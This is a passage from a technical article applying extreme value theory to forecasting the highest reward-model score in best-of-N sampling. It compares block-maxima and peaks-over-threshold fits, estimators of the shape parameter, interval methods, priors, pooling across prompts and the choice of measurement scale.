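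Fisher and Tippett's remedy, the *penultimate approximation*, uses the GEV distribution that fits best at each block size b instead of the limiting distribution. For Gaussian maxima, Smith and Weissman derive the shape parameter ξ = −1/t², where t solves φ(t)/t = 1/b and φ is the standard Gaussian density. The remaining error is of order 1/(log b)², which is much smaller than 1/log b for large blocks. The formula gives ξ = −0.10 at b = 1,000 and still −0.05 at b = 100,000. It is too crude for blocks of 20, where it gives −0.33.

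Lognormal scores mislead in the opposite direction, because their limit is also Gumbel but their penultimate ξ is positive, which makes the maxima look as if they came from a power law. If the logarithm of the score has standard deviation 1, Smith and Weissman's approximation gives ξ = 0.22 at b = 1,000 and 0.18 at b = 100,000.

The next table shows how the Gaussian illusion affects a long extrapolation. Both forecasts start from the exact values for blocks of 20, so all their error is bias.

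| Expected top score, Gaussian scores | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.24 | 3.85 | 4.38 |
| GEV with ξ = −0.14 | 3.20 | 3.71 | 4.07 |
| Gumbel, with ξ fixed at 0 | 3.52 | 4.50 | 5.47 |

The GEV forecast is nearly right at N = 1,000 and too low by 0.31 at N = 100,000. It also implies that no score can exceed 5.0, although the true expected top score at N = 10 million is about 5.3.

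Fixing ξ at 0 makes the forecast much worse, even though Gaussian maxima converge to a Gumbel distribution. In the Gumbel row, every doubling of N adds as much as the first, and the forecast is 1.09 too high by N = 100,000. Smith and Weissman accordingly advise fitting the full GEV family without formally testing whether ξ is zero. They also warn against reading a negative estimate as evidence of a real upper limit, so the estimate of −0.04 gives the developer no reason to think that the reward model has a maximum score.

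### Choosing the block size

Larger blocks reduce this bias but leave fewer maxima to fit. The table repeats the Gaussian calculation for several block sizes, again without sampling error.

| Block size | Blocks in 300 scores | ξ | Forecast at N = 100,000 (true value 4.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | −0.16 | 3.92 |
| 20 | 15 | −0.14 | 4.07 |
| 50 | 6 | −0.12 | 4.21 |
| 100 | 3 | −0.10 | 4.27 |

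Increasing the block size from 20 to 100 removes about two thirds of the bias, but leaves the developer fitting three parameters to three maxima. In general, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of blocks, while the bias depends on how closely the maxima of blocks that size follow a GEV distribution. Dombry and Ferreira give an exact expression for the bias in large samples and show that it becomes negligible only if the block size grows fast enough relative to the number of blocks.

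No single block size suits every distribution. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak–over–threshold approach* (2018) gives the extreme case of scores that follow a Fréchet distribution, where blocks of size 1 are enough because every score is already GEV-distributed. For Gaussian scores, the table shows a visible error even with blocks of 100.

The developer can refit with several block sizes to see whether ξ changes, but this check has little power with 300 scores. The drift in the table, from −0.16 to −0.10, is much smaller than the standard error of 0.2, so the developer could not distinguish it from noise. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, sampling error is a larger problem than bias at this sample size, which favours small blocks. Halving the block size from 20 to 10 raises the bias at N = 100,000 from 0.31 to 0.46, but it doubles the number of maxima and cuts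 the standard error of ξ to about 0.14.

The argument for small blocks depends on the tail changing smoothly. The maximum of a block of 10 typically comes from about the top 10% of scores, while the maximum of 100,000 samples depends on the top 0.001%. If, for example, one response in a thousand is of a kind that scores far above the rest, 99% of blocks of 10 and 98% of blocks of 20 contain none. The fit then describes the ordinary responses, however many blocks there are. Block maxima also waste data, because a block's second-highest score is discarded even when it exceeds most other blocks' maxima. Fitting every score above a threshold avoids this.

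## Is it better to fit every value above a threshold?

The block maxima included only 14 of the 30 highest painkiller scores, and they also included a score of 1.1 because the other scores in its block were even lower. *Peaks over threshold* instead uses every score above a chosen high value t.

### The threshold theorem

If a score X is above t, its *excess* is X − t. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from 1974 and 1975, describes the excesses when t is high. As t rises towards the highest possible score, their distribution approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution* (GPD), in which the chance that an excess is larger than y is

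(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

wherever the bracket is positive. For ξ = 0 this becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. For negative ξ the tail ends at t − σ/ξ. The theorem covers exactly the distributions whose block maxima have a GEV limit, and ξ is the same in both. The scale σ depends on t. Since the analyst chooses t, there are only two parameters to fit instead of three.

The GPD is used to model excesses over a threshold because it is the only family of distributions that keeps its form when the threshold is raised. The GEV owes its role to a similar stability property. Scores above a higher threshold t + d are also above t, so the same formula must describe both sets of excesses. If the excesses over t follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, dividing the chance of exceeding t + d + y by the chance of exceeding t + d gives another GPD with the same ξ and scale σ + ξd.

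To turn a fit into a forecast, let ζ be the share of scores above t. One draw exceeds a higher value x with probability ζ[1 + ξ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/N gives the return level,

t + (σ/ξ)[(Nζ)^ξ − 1].

The probability that all N draws stay below x is approximately exp(−N × the chance that one draw exceeds x). That is a GEV distribution in x, and its mean is the expected top score,

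t + (σ/ξ)[Γ(1 − ξ)(Nζ)^ξ − 1].

For ξ = 0, the two formulas become t + σ ln(Nζ) and t + σ[ln(Nζ) + 0.577]. Joe (1987), in *Estimation of Quantiles of the Maximum of N-Observations*, instead estimated quantiles of the top score, which exist even when its mean does not.

### From the top 30 to N = 100,000

The developer takes the 31st highest score, 1.27, as the threshold, so ζ = 0.1. To two decimal places, the 30 scores above it are

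2.90, 2.52, 2.34, 2.23, 2.13, 2.04, 1.98, 1.93, 1.88, 1.84, 1.79, 1.74, 1.71, 1.68, 1.65, 1.62, 1.59, 1.56, 1.53, 1.51, 1.48, 1.46, 1.43, 1.41, 1.39, 1.37, 1.35, 1.33, 1.31, 1.29.

Probability-weighted moments again need only arithmetic. The average excess is 0.463. The smaller of two excesses, averaged over all 435 pairs, is 0.251. For a GPD these averages should be σ/(1 − ξ) and σ/(2 − ξ), so

ξ = 1 − 0.251/(0.463 − 0.251) = −0.18,

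σ = 0.463 × (1 − ξ) = 0.55.

Ferreira and de Haan give the same estimator with a slightly different weighting of the pairs.

| N | Nζ | Return level | Expected top score | Forecast from block maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.98 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 4.02 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 4.69 |

The two methods use the same 300 scores, but their forecasts at N = 100,000 differ by 0.92. The threshold fit also implies that no score can exceed 4.31. That ceiling may be an artifact like the one Gaussian scores produce in block maxima. With unlimited Gaussian data, a fit to the top 10% would also give ξ = −0.18, and its forecast at N = 100,000 would be 3.87, below the true value of 4.38.

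The threshold forecast depends less on the single highest score than the block-maxima forecast does. Raising that score from 2.9 to 3.3 increases the block-maxima forecast from 4.69 to 7.2, but the threshold forecast only from 3.77 to 4.42. The effect is smaller because the top score is one of 30 in the average excess and is never the smaller of a pair.

### Four estimators of ξ

The table applies four common estimators to the same 30 scores.

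| Estimator | Values of ξ it permits | ξ from the top 30 | Expected top score at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | above −1/2 | −0.23 | 3.47 |
| Probability-weighted moments | below 1/2 | −0.18 | 3.77 |
| Dekkers–Einmahl–de Haan | any | −0.21 | 3.53 |
| Hill | above 0 | +0.29 | 23.3 |

The first two limits are the same as for block maxima. Bücher and Zhou report in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak–over–threshold approach* that the estimates still converge to the truth beyond these limits, as long as ξ is above −1 for the first and below 1 for the second.

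Maximum likelihood searches for the ξ and σ that maximise

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ),

where k is the number of excesses yᵢ. With k = 30 this function is very flat. Moving ξ from −0.23 to −0.16, with σ readjusted, lowers it by less than 0.1, and a 95% confidence interval would include anything that lowers it by less than 1.9.

The Hill estimator is the average logarithm of the ratio between each top score and the threshold:

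ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(Xᵢ/t).

The estimator requires a positive threshold t. Every score in the sum is above t, so every ratio is above 1, every logarithm is positive, and the estimate is positive whatever the data. Even uniform scores, whose true ξ is −1, would appear to have a power-law tail.

The Hill estimate also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained only on comparisons. If the developer adds 10 to every score, the ranking and the gaps between scores stay the same, but the Hill estimate falls from 0.29 to 0.04. The return level at N = 100,000, converted back to the original scale, drops from 18 to about 6. The Hill estimator is good when there are independent reasons to expect a power law and the scale has a natural zero, as with the sizes of insurance claims, but reward scores meet neither condition.

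The Dekkers–Einmahl–de Haan estimator, often called the moment estimator, corrects Hill so that it can go negative. Let M₁ be the Hill estimate and M₂ the average of the squared logarithms. Then

ξ = M₁ + 1 − ½/(1 − M₁²/M₂).

Here M₁ = 0.289 and M₂ = 0.1252, which gives an estimate of −0.21. For an exact power law, M₂ tends to 2M₁² and the correction tends to zero. Like the Hill estimator, the moment estimator requires positive scores, and its result changes if a constant is added to every score.

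The study usually cited on choosing between maximum likelihood and moments in small samples is a 1987 simulation by Hosking and Wallis, who drew samples from exact GPDs with five values of ξ between −0.4 and 0.4. According to Ashkar and Tatsambon (2007), in *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model*, probability-weighted moments and the ordinary method of moments (which matches the mean and variance) had smaller bias and error than maximum likelihood for samples of fewer than 500. Hosking and Wallis's search for the maximum of the likelihood also often found no answer, failing more than 41% of the time with 15 excesses and ξ = −0.4.

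Ashkar and Tatsambon repeated the experiment with a newer algorithm, which never failed. They found that the better method depends on ξ. When they used 25 excesses to estimate the value exceeded once in 100 excesses, the relative error at ξ = 0.2 was 58% for maximum likelihood and 46% for probability-weighted moments. At ξ = −0.4, maximum likelihood was more accurate, with an error of 16% against 23%.

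They also found that moment methods can produce an impossible fit, with a ceiling below a score already in the sample. At ξ = −0.4, probability-weighted moments did this in 19% of samples of 25 and 22% of samples of 100, while maximum likelihood never did. The developer's fitted ceiling of 4.31 passes this check because it is above the highest score, 2.9. The check is easy to run and worth running every time.

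*Improving PWM Methods for the GEV Distribution* summarises a further objection to probability-weighted moments, made by Coles and Dixon. The method assumes in advance that ξ is below 1, since the formula above subtracts a positive number from 1. Coles and Dixon argued that anyone who can justify that assumption could also build it into maximum likelihood, by penalising high values of ξ. Part of the advantage of probability-weighted moments in small samples may therefore come from the extra assumption.

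### Choosing the threshold

The threshold involves the same trade-off as the block size. Lowering it leaves more scores to fit but increases the bias. Theory requires k to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, but Bücher and Zhou call these conditions "useless in guiding the practical choice".

One traditional aid is the *mean-excess plot*, which shows the average excess over each possible threshold. Where the GPD holds and ξ is below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst looks for the point beyond which it is straight. For the painkiller scores, the average excess is 0.463 over a threshold of 1.27, 0.404 over 1.62 and 0.380 over 1.98. The slope between the first two points gives ξ = −0.20, and the slope between the last two gives −0.07. This apparent bend could be noise, because the standard error of the middle value alone is about 0.09, larger than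 either drop in the average excess.

A *parameter-stability plot* shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold, and the analyst picks a threshold from the first stretch where the estimate is roughly constant. The next table compares three points from the developer's plot with the values Gaussian scores would produce without sampling error. The standard errors are large-sample values for probability-weighted moments.

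| Scores above threshold | Gaussian scores: ξ | Gaussian scores: forecast at N = 100,000 (true value 4.38) | Standard error of ξ | Developer's ξ | Developer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.18 | 3.87 | 0.23 | −0.18 | 3.77 |
| 15 | −0.14 | 4.07 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 4.45 |
| 6 | −0.11 | 4.22 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 4.70 |

The developer's ξ rises steadily without leveling off. The total rise of 0.14 is smaller than the smallest standard error in the table, so it could be bias from a low threshold, noise, or both. Yet the forecast changes by almost 1. Using a low threshold doesn't help, because with Gaussian scores the top 60 would give ξ = −0.23 and a forecast of 3.54 even without sampling error. A few hundred samples leave only a narrow range of thresholds between too much bias and too much noise, and the best threshold in that range can't be determined from the data. Fitting a Gaussian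 tail directly would avoid the bias, but only if the tail is Gaussian.

Automatic rules make the choice repeatable. Some estimate the mean squared error at each k, for example with a double bootstrap, and take the k that minimises it. Others correct the estimator for bias, which allows a larger k. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) also lists a rule that tests the fit at a series of thresholds and adjusts for the number of tests. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova, 2019) proposes two rules that need no tuning. One measures how far the gaps between the logarithms of successive top values depart from an exponential distribution, and the other estimates the mean squared error of the Hill estimator. Both suit power-law tails, so a developer would first need to know the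 sign of ξ.

Even a century of data may not be enough to show where the threshold should go. *A comparative simulation study of the annual maxima and the peaks-over-threshold methods* (Caires, 2009) describes a study in which van den Brink and colleagues used a climate model to simulate 7,540 years of North Sea storm surges and split them into 65 records of 116 years each. They found no objective way to choose a threshold from a single record, so they preferred annual maxima.

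### Blocks or thresholds?

The evidence is mixed on whether fitting every value above a threshold is more efficient, though statisticians long assumed it was, because it uses all the large values. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how many values each method is given.

Caires simulated 100,000 samples for each of several sizes and values of ξ, drawing the maxima from exact GEV distributions and the excesses from exact GPDs. With 50 values each, the root-mean-square error of ξ was 0.11–0.12 for maxima and 0.17–0.20 for excesses, as ξ ranged from −0.3 to 0.1. With 100 excesses against 50 maxima, the errors were about equal, and with more than two excesses per block, the threshold method had smaller errors. An earlier study by Cunnane, which assumed ξ = 0 and used maximum likelihood, found the two methods equal at 1.65 excesses per block. The developer has 30 excesses and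 15 blocks, or two excesses per block, so neither method should have a clear advantage in sampling error.

A maximum carries more information than an excess because it summarises a whole block, but the analyst chooses how many excesses to use. Caires expected at least five usable storm peaks a year in Dutch wave, wind and water-level data, and therefore recommended the threshold method for the Dutch sea defences. Van den Brink's group recommended the opposite, mainly because it disagreed with Caires about how easy it is to find a good threshold.

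The values in these simulations already follow the limiting distribution, so there is no bias from a poor limiting approximation. Ferreira and de Haan included that bias in a large-sample comparison of the two methods, using probability-weighted moments for both. For the same k, block maxima always had lower variance. They also had larger bias, except in the limiting case of very slow convergence, where the biases were equal. Gaussian scores fall under that exception. Consistent with this, in the running example with unlimited Gaussian data, a fit to the top 15 of every 300 scores and a fit to the maxima of blocks of 20 both forecast 4.07 at N = 100,000.

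Ferreira and de Haan find that, when each method uses its own best k, block maxima have a lower mean squared error than thresholds over a wide range of ξ, including negative and slightly positive values. Thresholds can have the lower error only when ξ is above about 0.2. These results apply only to probability-weighted moments. Bücher and Zhou, drawing also on work by Dombry and Ferreira, report that thresholds do better than block maxima with maximum likelihood, and that thresholds with maximum likelihood have the smallest error of the four combinations of method and estimator, for ξ between −1/2 and 1/2.

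The distribution of the scores can matter more than the estimator. Bücher and Zhou compare how fast the error in ξ can shrink as n grows. For exponential, uniform and exact Pareto data, the GPD holds at every threshold, so the threshold method converges faster. Block maxima converge faster for data that follow a GEV distribution. For Gaussian and gamma data, both methods converge very slowly, and neither has a better rate.

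In *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, Belzile and Davison (2020) studied confidence intervals for high quantiles and found that inference from maxima generally withstands mild departures from the model, but inference from threshold excesses can be badly biased. More refined approximations may reduce that bias, at least in moderate samples.

With 300 responses, there is no general reason to prefer either method. Running both takes little extra work, and a gap like the one between 3.77 and 4.69 is a useful sign that the sample is too small to settle the answer.

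### Would the highest score do as well?

Both fits should at least beat the plug-in forecast, which at large N is just the highest of the 300 scores. But the plug-in forecast has no parameters to estimate.

When N is smaller than the sample size n, the smoothed plug-in estimator that Moriyama tested is hard to beat unless the tail is heavy. For a power law with ξ = 0.1, 256 samples and N = 64, its average squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.052 for a GEV fitted to four block maxima. With ξ = 2 and N = 16, the GEV had the smaller error, 0.045 compared with 0.222 for the plug-in estimator.

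For exponential data, the plug-in did better than the GEV at every N that Moriyama tried, but the comparison put the GEV at an unnecessary disadvantage. The blocks were smaller than N (about 17 for N = 64), and the fit was not rescaled to the larger size. Moriyama (2022), in *A semiparametric probability distribution estimator of sample maximums*, proposes mixing the two estimates in proportions chosen by cross-validation or maximum likelihood.

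For N above n, published simulations of threshold fits allow a rough comparison. At N = 1,000, the developer's problem has about 30 excesses and Nζ = 100, close to a case that Ashkar and Tatsambon simulated with 25 excesses. At N = 100,000, a fit to the top 50 scores has Nζ of about 17,000, close to a case that Caires simulated with 50 excesses and Nζ = 20,000. The table converts the errors in these simulations to the scale of the scores. The Gaussian row allows for bias and uses the results for ξ = −0.2, which is about what a fit to Gaussian scores would find. The uniform and Pareto rows come from large-sample formulas for the top 30 scores, using probability-weighted moments for the uniform row and the Hill estimator for the Pareto row.

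| True distribution of the 300 scores | Highest score, N = 1,000 | Threshold fit, N = 1,000 | Highest score, N = 100,000 | Threshold fit, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 20 | factor of 2.3 |

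The entries are root-mean-square errors, except in the last row, where they are typical multiplicative errors. With a hard ceiling, the highest score is the better forecast at both values of N. With a power law, the threshold fit is better, and its advantage grows quickly with N/n. But that row overstates the fit's accuracy, because it assumes the developer already knows that the tail is a power law and which zero to measure it from.

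In between, extreme value theory does surprisingly poorly. When N is about three times n, the fit is about as accurate as the highest score for Gaussian scores and slightly more accurate for exponential ones. When N is 333 times n, the fit is no better than the highest score for Gaussian scores and clearly worse for exponential ones. Block maxima also do poorly. Converting Caires's errors for 20 maxima in the same way gives about 1.8 for Gaussian scores and about 10 for exponential ones.

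With exponential scores and N = 100,000, though, the highest of 300 scores is nearly always too low a forecast, while the fit is too high in some samples and too low in others. The fit's root-mean-square error is large mainly because a few samples give a positive ξ and an enormous forecast. A developer who mainly fears underestimating the top score may still prefer the fit.

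## How much does uncertainty about the tail matter?

Much of the error in these forecasts comes from the estimate of ξ, the exponent in the threshold formula t + (σ/ξ)[(Nζ)^ξ − 1]. At N = 100,000, with a tenth of the scores above the threshold, the formula raises 10,000 to the power ξ, so a small error in ξ becomes a large error in the forecast.

### From ξ to the forecast

Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, work out how precisely maximum likelihood estimates ξ and σ from the top k of n samples. If k is large but still a small fraction of n, and ξ is above −1/2, the estimates are roughly Gaussian. The standard error of ξ is

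(1 + ξ)/√k,

and the standard error of σ, as a fraction of σ, is √(2 + 2ξ + ξ²)/√k. With 30 excesses and ξ = 0, the standard error of ξ is 0.18, and a 95% interval is 0.36 wide on each side. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 400 excesses, or 4,000 responses if the developer keeps using the top tenth. None of this includes the bias from a threshold that is too low.

The next table gives the range of return levels implied by the interval for ξ, measured in units of σ above the threshold.

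| N | ξ = 0 | ξ from −0.36 to 0.36, σ held fixed | ξ from −0.36 to 0.36, σ adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 12 | 3.1 to 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 2.5 to 31 | 3.5 to 20 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 2.7 to 74 | 3.6 to 47 |

The last column accounts for the correlation between the estimates of σ and ξ, which is −0.71 at ξ = 0. Either a large σ or a large ξ can produce high scores, so a fit that overestimates one tends to underestimate the other. Near ξ = 0, raising ξ by 0.1 lowers the best-fitting σ by about 10%. Accounting for the correlation narrows the ranges considerably, but at N = 100,000 the top of the range is still 13 times the bottom.

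Holding σ fixed can even contradict the data. The painkiller scores have an average excess of 0.463, which is the estimate of σ when ξ = 0. Combining that σ with ξ = −0.36 would cap the scores at 2.56, but the developer has already seen a score of 2.9.

### How far the theory allows

For a power-law tail, the forecast is roughly proportional to (Nζ)^ξ, so an error of δ in ξ multiplies the forecast by exp(δ ln(Nζ)). Since δ is of order 1/√k, the extrapolation is reliable only if ln(Nζ) is small compared with √k. *Improving precipitation forecasts using extreme quantile regression* (2018) proves a result of this kind. Because ζ = k/n, the condition is that ln(kN/n)/√k goes to zero as the sample grows, which is similar to Ferreira and de Haan's condition for block maxima.

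With k = 30, this ratio is already 0.84 at N = 1,000, and it rises to 1.26 at N = 10,000 and 1.68 at N = 100,000. To reduce the ratio to 0.2 at N = 100,000, the developer would need about 2,100 excesses, which requires about 21,000 responses.

The condition describes a limit, so it is a poor guide at any particular sample size. *Estimation of conditional extreme risk measures from heavy-tailed elliptical random vectors* (2018) takes the condition from a textbook by de Haan and Ferreira. It gives an example in which k and N are both powers of n. The condition then holds for any power, so in the limit, extrapolating from n samples to n², or even to n¹⁰, is acceptable. The developer's largest N is close to 300². But if k is a tenth of n and N = n², the ratio doesn't fall to about 0.2 until n reaches 100,000.

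The error grows at different rates for different tails. In Ferreira and de Haan's theorem for ξ of either sign, the forecast's error in units of the scale is of order q/√k, where

q = ∫₁^T s^(ξ−1) ln s ds

and T is the extrapolation factor, here Nζ. For negative ξ, q never exceeds 1/ξ², because the forecast approaches a ceiling. For ξ = 0 it is half the square of ln T, so going from N = 1,000 to N = 100,000 doubles the forecast height and quadruples the error from ξ. For positive ξ the error grows as a power of N.

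### Intervals for the forecast

The simplest confidence interval comes from the *delta method*, which treats the forecast as a linear function of ξ and σ near their estimates, calculates its standard error, and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast. *Profile likelihood* finds the best-fitting tail that implies each possible value of the forecast, and keeps the value if that tail's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The table shows both intervals for the painkiller scores, for which maximum likelihood gave ξ = −0.23.

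| N | Return level | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.89 | 2.39 to 3.39 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 | 2.8 to 8.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.44 | 2.24 to 4.65 | 2.9 to 14.4 |

The delta-method limits are inconsistent with each other because the lower limit falls as N rises, although a return level can only go up. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns of this problem. A return level of 2.24 at N = 100,000 would also mean that only one response in 100,000 scores above 2.24, but three of the developer's 300 already do.

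At N = 100,000, the profile interval extends 0.5 below the estimate of 3.44 and 11 above it, because a tail with ξ = 0.22 fits the 30 excesses almost as well as one with ξ = −0.23. A developer who reported only the estimate would badly mislead readers about the range of values the data allow.

Belzile and Davison tested how often such intervals contain the truth. They simulated samples of 1,800 values, fitted the top 20 or 60, and forecast the maximum of 9,000. An upper limit with a nominal error rate of 5% should be too low in 5% of samples. For Gaussian data and the expected maximum, these were the actual rates:

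| Method | 20 excesses | 60 excesses |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method, on a log scale | 31% | 32% |
| Profile likelihood | 2% | 11.5% |
| Profile likelihood with a higher-order correction | 0% | 5% |

They conclude that nobody should use the delta method for these forecasts. The profile intervals had good coverage overall, but with 60 excesses they tended to be too low, partly because maximum likelihood underestimates ξ in small samples of excesses, even when the generalized Pareto distribution is exactly right. The correction fixes this with 60 excesses, but with 20 it makes the intervals too wide, almost twice the width of the uncorrected ones. The simulated forecasts extrapolated to five times the sample size. The developer's extrapolate to between 3 and 333 times, and coverage could be much worse at the largest multiples.

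Bayesian intervals start from a prior distribution for ξ and σ, update it with the data, and report the range that contains 95% of the resulting forecasts. Bousquet and Keller (2017), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, say that many practitioners choose this approach because small samples leave the parameters so uncertain. The intervals can be wrong if the prior is wrong. A 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time on average over cases drawn from its prior, but it may do so much less often for a particular reward model. Forecasting an expected top score also requires a prior that rules out values of ξ of 1 or more, such as the one in *Practical strategies for GEV-based regression models for extremes* (2021).

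### Assuming more about ξ

The most drastic way to narrow the interval is to fix ξ at zero. The developer then estimates only σ, and the delta-method interval at N = 100,000 is 4.0 to 7.1. But for Gaussian scores, fixing ξ at zero biases the estimate upward, as it does with block maxima. Even with unlimited data, a fit to the top tenth of scores would give a return level of 5.6, while the true level is 4.3.

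A milder approach is to penalise unlikely values of ξ, as Coles and Dixon suggested in 1999. The analyst subtracts their penalty from the log-likelihood. It is zero when ξ ≤ 0, rises as ξ/(1 − ξ) in its default form when ξ is between 0 and 1, and rules out ξ ≥ 1. The penalty protects against implausibly heavy fitted tails, but it would not change the developer's estimate of −0.23. At ξ = 0.22 it is only 0.28, so it would lower the upper confidence limit slightly.

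Another common penalty is λ(ξ − ξ₀)², where ξ₀ is a prior guess. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) points out that this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with mean ξ₀ and variance 1/(2λ). Bücher, Lilienthal and colleagues (2020), in *Penalized quasi-maximum likelihood estimation for extreme value models*, tested it on simulated samples of 50 block maxima with a true ξ of 0.4 and a deliberately wrong guess of 0.2. Every positive λ they tried gave a more accurate estimate of the 99th percentile than no penalty. The best was λ = 20, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.16. Penalizing toward the wrong guess added bias, but the reduction in variance outweighed it. They also found that using no penalty can still be best when the guess is much higher than the truth.

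Martins and Stedinger (2000) based their prior on knowledge of river floods. It restricts ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.122. By the formula of Drees and colleagues, it would take about 80 excesses to estimate ξ that precisely, and the developer has 30. The prior therefore has more influence than the data:

| Assumption about ξ | Estimated ξ | Return level, N = 1,000 | Return level, N = 100,000 |
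|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian prior, mean 0, standard deviation 0.16 | −0.09 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Martins and Stedinger's flood prior | +0.02 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| ξ = 0 exactly | 0 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

With the flood prior, the 95% range for ξ is about −0.2 to 0.27. The profile range, restricted to ξ above −1/2, is −0.5 to 0.23. The prior removes the short tails but keeps the long ones, which a developer worried about underestimating the top score most needs to exclude.

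Even hydrologists disagree about this prior. *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019) calls it slightly too informative for its own flood records and uses a wider one. For daily maximum temperatures, which appear to have an upper limit, *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) uses a prior with a mean of −0.3. Each choice draws on knowledge of the physical process or on earlier records. A developer would need similar evidence about the reward model, and the best source is the model's scores on other prompts.

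### Pooling prompts

Hydrologists often have short records from many rivers. The *index-flood method* dates from 1960, and Hosking and Wallis develop it in a monograph. It assumes that every site in a region has the same flood distribution apart from a scale factor. For GEV distributions, this means μ/σ and ξ are the same at every site. Analysts divide each record by its own scale, often its average, and fit one tail to all of them.

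The zero of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. To pool the scores, the developer can subtract each prompt's threshold, divide each prompt's excesses by their average, and assume only that ξ is the same for all prompts. With 300 responses to each of 100 prompts, this gives 3,000 excesses and reduces the standard error of ξ from 0.18 to 0.018. If ξ is near zero, the forecast at N = 100,000 then ranges from 7.8 to 10.9 units of σ above the threshold across the 95% interval for ξ, instead of from 2.7 to 74. Most of the remaining error comes from σ, which the developer must still estimate separately for each prompt, with a standard error of 18%.

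Prompts suit this method better than rivers do in one respect. A model's responses to different prompts are drawn independently, whereas a single storm can flood a whole region, so the records of neighbouring rivers are correlated.

The weak point of pooling is the assumption of a common ξ. Bücher and colleagues relax it by penalising differences between sites, and the strength of the penalty sets how much the sites share. Pooling in this way can help a great deal even when the tails differ. In their simulation of monthly river maxima, ξ varied from 0.1 to 0.6 over the year, with 50 values for each month. Fitting each month separately gave a mean squared error of 1,728 for the 99th percentile of the annual maximum. A moderate penalty on differences between neighbouring months reduced it to 226, and a penalty ten times as strong gave 232.

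But such averages are a poor guide to a prompt with an unusual tail. If 99 prompts have light tails and one has a power-law tail, the pooled ξ will be too low for that one, and its top score at large N will be far above the forecast. Thirty excesses are too few to identify such a prompt reliably. Fitting each prompt separately, as Hsu and colleagues do, keeps these differences but brings back the sampling error.

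### The choice of scale

Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change which response best-of-N selects, but it can substantially change the estimate of ξ. If the developer squares the 30 highest painkiller scores and their threshold, probability-weighted moments give ξ = +0.06 instead of −0.18. The return level at N = 100,000, converted back to the original scale, rises from 3.73 to 4.42.

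Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, found the same effect in North Sea waves. Engineers care about both wave height and the drag on offshore structures, which is proportional to the square of the height. A fit to weekly maximum heights gave ξ = −0.12 and a hundred-year wave of 14.7 metres. A fit to the squared heights gave ξ = 0.11 and a hundred-year wave of 16.3 metres, after taking the square root. The 95% intervals for the two values of ξ did not overlap, and each excluded zero. Only the fit to the unsquared heights implied a maximum possible wave height.

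Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising scores to a positive power does not change ξ in the limit if ξ is zero or negative, and show that it does change the effective ξ at any finite block size or threshold. For Gaussian scores, squaring reduces the error of the extreme value approximation from order 1/log b to order 1/(log b)² for blocks of size b. The higher of the developer's two forecasts is therefore better if the scores are Gaussian, but 300 scores are too few to establish that they are.

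Wadsworth and colleagues estimate the power together with the tail, so the final interval includes uncertainty about the scale. This adds a fourth parameter to the GEV's three, and they had to rewrite the model to make the estimation practical. With only 15 block maxima or 30 excesses, the extra parameter would be very uncertain. A simpler check is to repeat the forecast on two or three plausible scales and see how much it changes.

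### Scores with a ceiling

Some reward models pass their raw output through a logistic function, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The scores then have a known ceiling of 1, but knowing it adds little. The profile interval of 2.9 to 14.4 becomes 0.95 to 1.00, which looks precise only because the function compresses large differences between high raw scores into tiny ones. If the raw scores are Gaussian, the transformed scores are another example of a distribution with a ceiling and a limiting ξ of zero, a case covered in papers such as *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*.

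A few hundred samples may provide almost no information about where an unknown ceiling lies. For the painkiller scores, the estimated ceiling is 3.73 by maximum likelihood and 4.31 by probability-weighted moments. The 95% profile interval runs from 2.93, just above the highest observed score, to infinity.

Even thousands of observations may not be enough to estimate an upper limit precisely. Belzile and Davison estimated the limit of human life from records of 3,836 Italians who had reached 105. Using ages above 105.5, they put it at 127.5 years, with a 95% interval of 122 to 139. When they raised the threshold by a year, the estimate rose to 138 years, with an interval of 125 to 300. The higher-order correction raised the upper end of that interval to 597. For thresholds above 107, they could not rule out that there is no limit.

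## Can resampling measure the forecast's error?

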